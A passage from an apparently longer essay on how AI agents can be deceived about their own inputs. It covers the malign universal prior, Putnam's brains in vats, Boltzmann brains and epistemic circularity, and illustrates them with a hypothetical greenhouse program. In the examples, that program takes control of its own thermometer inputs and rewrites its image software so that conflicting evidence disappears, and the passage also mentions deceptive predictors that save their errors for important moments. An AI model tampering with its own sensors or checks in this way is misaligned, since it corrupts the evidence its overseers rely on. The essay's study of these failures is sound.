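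He also lists what the simulators would need. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must have a lot of computing power, care about influencing other universes and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. The agent must also be able to work out what they want. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

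A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which makes the method computable and keeps a version of the guarantee about errors. Another objected that these limits would exclude our universe, which takes too long to simulate. The remaining programs would use shortcuts instead of simulating it, and some might be predictors with goals of their own, which could save their few errors for important moments.

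No real agent uses the universal prior, and Xu and Matolcsi both say the argument may have no practical relevance. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review of Xu's essay. She thinks any sufficiently powerful agent is vulnerable to this deception if it prefers simple explanations, can work out what simulators would do, and has hypotheses about its own inputs instead of about the world. The last condition suggests a remedy, because if the greenhouse program's hypotheses described the greenhouse and the rest of the world, the true one wouldn't need hundreds of extra bits to locate a thermometer.

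### What a brain in a vat can think

Hilary Putnam offered a different kind of defence in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined brains that have always been in vats, connected to a machine that gives them experiences like ours. Nobody built the machine, and nobody outside has ever spoken to the brains. Putnam argued that such a brain could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat".

On Putnam's causal theory of reference, an English speaker's word "vat" refers to vats because speakers have dealt with them. The brain in the vat has had no such contact, so its word refers at most to something in the machine, such as the signals that produce its vat-like experiences. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it means that it is a brain in a vat within its apparent world, which is false because there it has a body and walks around. The thought is also false for anyone who isn't in a vat,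 so it is false no matter who thinks it.

Thomas Nagel objected that a person who accepts Putnam's argument can still wonder whether they are in a situation they have no words to describe.

The argument also depends on the brain having been in the vat all its life. If someone put a person's brain in a vat last night, their word "vat" still refers to vats this morning, so they can correctly believe they are in one, and most of their beliefs about their surroundings are false. An agent that takes control of its own inputs starts in this position. If it then revises itself for months, as the greenhouse program did under the cap, its beliefs may come to be about whatever now produces its inputs. They would then be true again, but the agent would no longer be able to represent its mistake.

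The argument also does not clearly apply to simulations. A computer inside a simulation performs real computations, so a simulated agent has had contact with computation. It can probably think, correctly, that it is part of a computation.

### Hypotheses that undermine their own evidence

The physicist Sean Carroll proposed another defence in "Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad" (2017). According to some theories of cosmology, the universe will last so long that random movements of matter will occasionally form a short-lived brain with false memories, called a Boltzmann brain. If there are enough of these brains, nearly every observer with a given physicist's memories is one of them.

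A physicist who accepts such a theory should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But then their memories of telescopes and experiments would be accidents, and they would have no reason to accept the theory. Carroll, using a term from the philosopher David Albert, calls such a theory cognitively unstable. He recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or close to zero.

A crude model illustrates the instability. Suppose the greenhouse program finds a message in its memory that says everything in its memory is random noise. If the program trusts the message completely, its probability for this claim is 0.9. If it ignores the message, the probability is 0.1. Let x be its current probability that its memory is noise, and suppose its trust in the message is 1 − x. Its next probability is then

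0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.9, the probability falls to 0.18, rises to about 0.76, falls to about 0.30, and eventually settles at 0.5. In this model, high confidence undermines itself but serious doubt doesn't. Carroll's recommendation to start near zero therefore needs another reason, which is that an agent can't do science while doubting all its records. This justifies setting the hypothesis aside but isn't evidence that it is false. If the memory had failed, the program would be wrong to ignore the message.

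A hypothesis has this problem only if the evidence for it comes through a source that would be unreliable if the hypothesis were true. If the program sees on a camera that the leaves are drooping and infers that a cap covers its thermometer, the inference is stable, because a covered thermometer gives no reason to doubt the camera.

Bostrom's original simulation argument (2003) uses evidence about how powerful computers could become. If that evidence comes from a simulated world, it may not apply to the world outside, so the argument partly undermines itself. But a simulated agent's memories can still be accurate records of the simulated world, and that world may closely resemble the one outside, so the argument undermines itself much less than the argument that one is a Boltzmann brain.

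Christiano's simulators avoid the problem almost entirely. The agent's reason for believing in them is that their program is short, which it can calculate without trusting any observation. They also have to reproduce its past observations exactly, so believing in them gives the agent no reason to doubt its records and changes only its next forecast. Carroll's defence therefore works much better against hypotheses on which the agent is completely confused than against a competent deceiver.

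### Checking faculties with the same faculties

Deciding which sources to trust raises a more general problem, which William Alston named epistemic circularity in 1986. To show that the senses are reliable, a person has to cite times when the senses were right, and the person knows about those times through the senses.

Jonathan Vogel's example of a petrol gauge shows how little such a check can achieve. A driver who has never tested her gauge sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and from this concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. The greenhouse program could give its capped thermometer a perfect record in the same way. The gardener's separate frost records would be a better test because they could differ from the thermometer's readings, but the program still needs working code to read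 them.

Defenders of default self-trust reply that every agent has to trust something without proof. Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that it is arbitrary to trust reason but demand proof from the senses, since both have the same origin. More recently, Crispin Wright has argued that people are entitled to rely on their faculties without evidence, unless they have a particular reason for doubt, because every inquiry has to take something for granted. Bayesian philosophers often say something similar about induction. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), their usual view is that the justification for learning from experience is always relative, so no prior is universal.

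In "I Can't Believe I'm Stupid" (2005), Andy Egan and Adam Elga consider what an agent should do once it has a reason for doubt. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. An agent should stop relying on a faculty it learns is unreliable, but it can still use an anti-reliable one by believing the opposite of what it suggests.

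They prove limits on how mistaken a reasonable agent can consider itself to be. In a simple case, if the greenhouse program gives a probability of 0.8 to each of ten predictions, it has to expect eight of them to come true, because the expected number of true predictions is the sum of their probabilities. If it then learns that only three in ten of its predictions of this kind come true, and it has no other evidence about them, it should lower each probability to 0.3. It then expects three to come true and no longer considers its current beliefs mistaken.

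So an agent can think its methods are bad, or that its past beliefs were mostly wrong, but not that most of what it is now confident of is false. Egan and Elga's result is compatible with default self-trust. It describes how specific evidence should reduce that trust. The program's correction works because the program can still trust its tally of past predictions. If the same fault affected the tally, the program would have no sound basis for the correction.

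Neither view guarantees anchoring. Wright's entitlement applies equally to an agent whose senses work and to one that has been deceived from the start, and the program's expected number of successes matches its probabilities even if all ten predictions fail. An agent can, however, keep sources of evidence that can contradict one another. If the camera shows drooping leaves while the thermometer reads 20, the program has a reason to investigate, though the conflict doesn't show which source to doubt. If the program rewrites its image software until the camera agrees with the thermometer, their agreement is no longer evidence for either.
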